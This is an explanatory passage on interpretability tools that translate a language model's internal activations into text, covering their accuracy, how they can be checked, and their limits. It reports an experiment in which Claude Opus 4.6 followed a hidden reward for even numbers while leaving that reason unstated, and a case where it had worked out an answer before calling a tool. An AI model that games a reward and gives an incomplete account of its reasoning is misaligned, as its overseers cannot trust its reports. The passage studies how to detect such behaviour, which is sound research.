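A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and guessing the average scores 0. Anthropic's translators reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The translations have exposed reasons that a model left out. In the rigged-tool case, they suggested that Claude had already worked out 491 before it called the tool, and a separate trace of the model's features supported this. In another experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the reward appeared in the translations.

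The researchers then edited the translation so that it described a penalty instead of a reward, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activity at a single point. Odd answers became much more common. This is better evidence than the translation alone, because it shows that the reward affected the answer. A similar edit, meant to change the rhyme the model had planned for a poem from "rabbit" to "mouse", worked about half the time.

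A description can get a good reconstruction score and still be false. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, researchers trained two translators for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, starting one from sensible descriptions of text and the other from deliberately false ones. Their final scores were almost the same, 0.70 and 0.68, yet only 7.6 percent of the first translator's claims about the text were plausible, and only 0.7 percent of the second's. One possible reason for the similar scores is that both translators usually quoted the last word correctly, which provides most of the information needed for reconstruction.

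The translator is itself a language model, so it can produce a convincing explanation that isn't based on the network's activity, a problem similar to the one with unrestricted maps. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a more limited tool, the J++ lens, which uses one linear map per layer to read out the concepts a model is representing. The lens is less able to add information that isn't in the activity, but it doesn't produce a connected explanation.

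Anthropic's translator for Opus 4.6 is more accurate than the ones for Qwen. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that 64 percent of its claims about a text's theme were plausible, but only 24 percent of its claims about details were. They therefore advise readers to look for themes and to give more weight to claims that recur at several points in the text. They could measure accuracy only for claims about the text, which can be checked against the original. Claims about what the model was thinking have no original to check against, so each one needs experimental support.

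On 3 December 2026, Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted its focus from fully understanding the mechanisms of networks to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 18 months. The team is concerned that written reasoning will reveal less as models do more of their thinking internally, so it sees a more urgent need to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that inspect activations directly.
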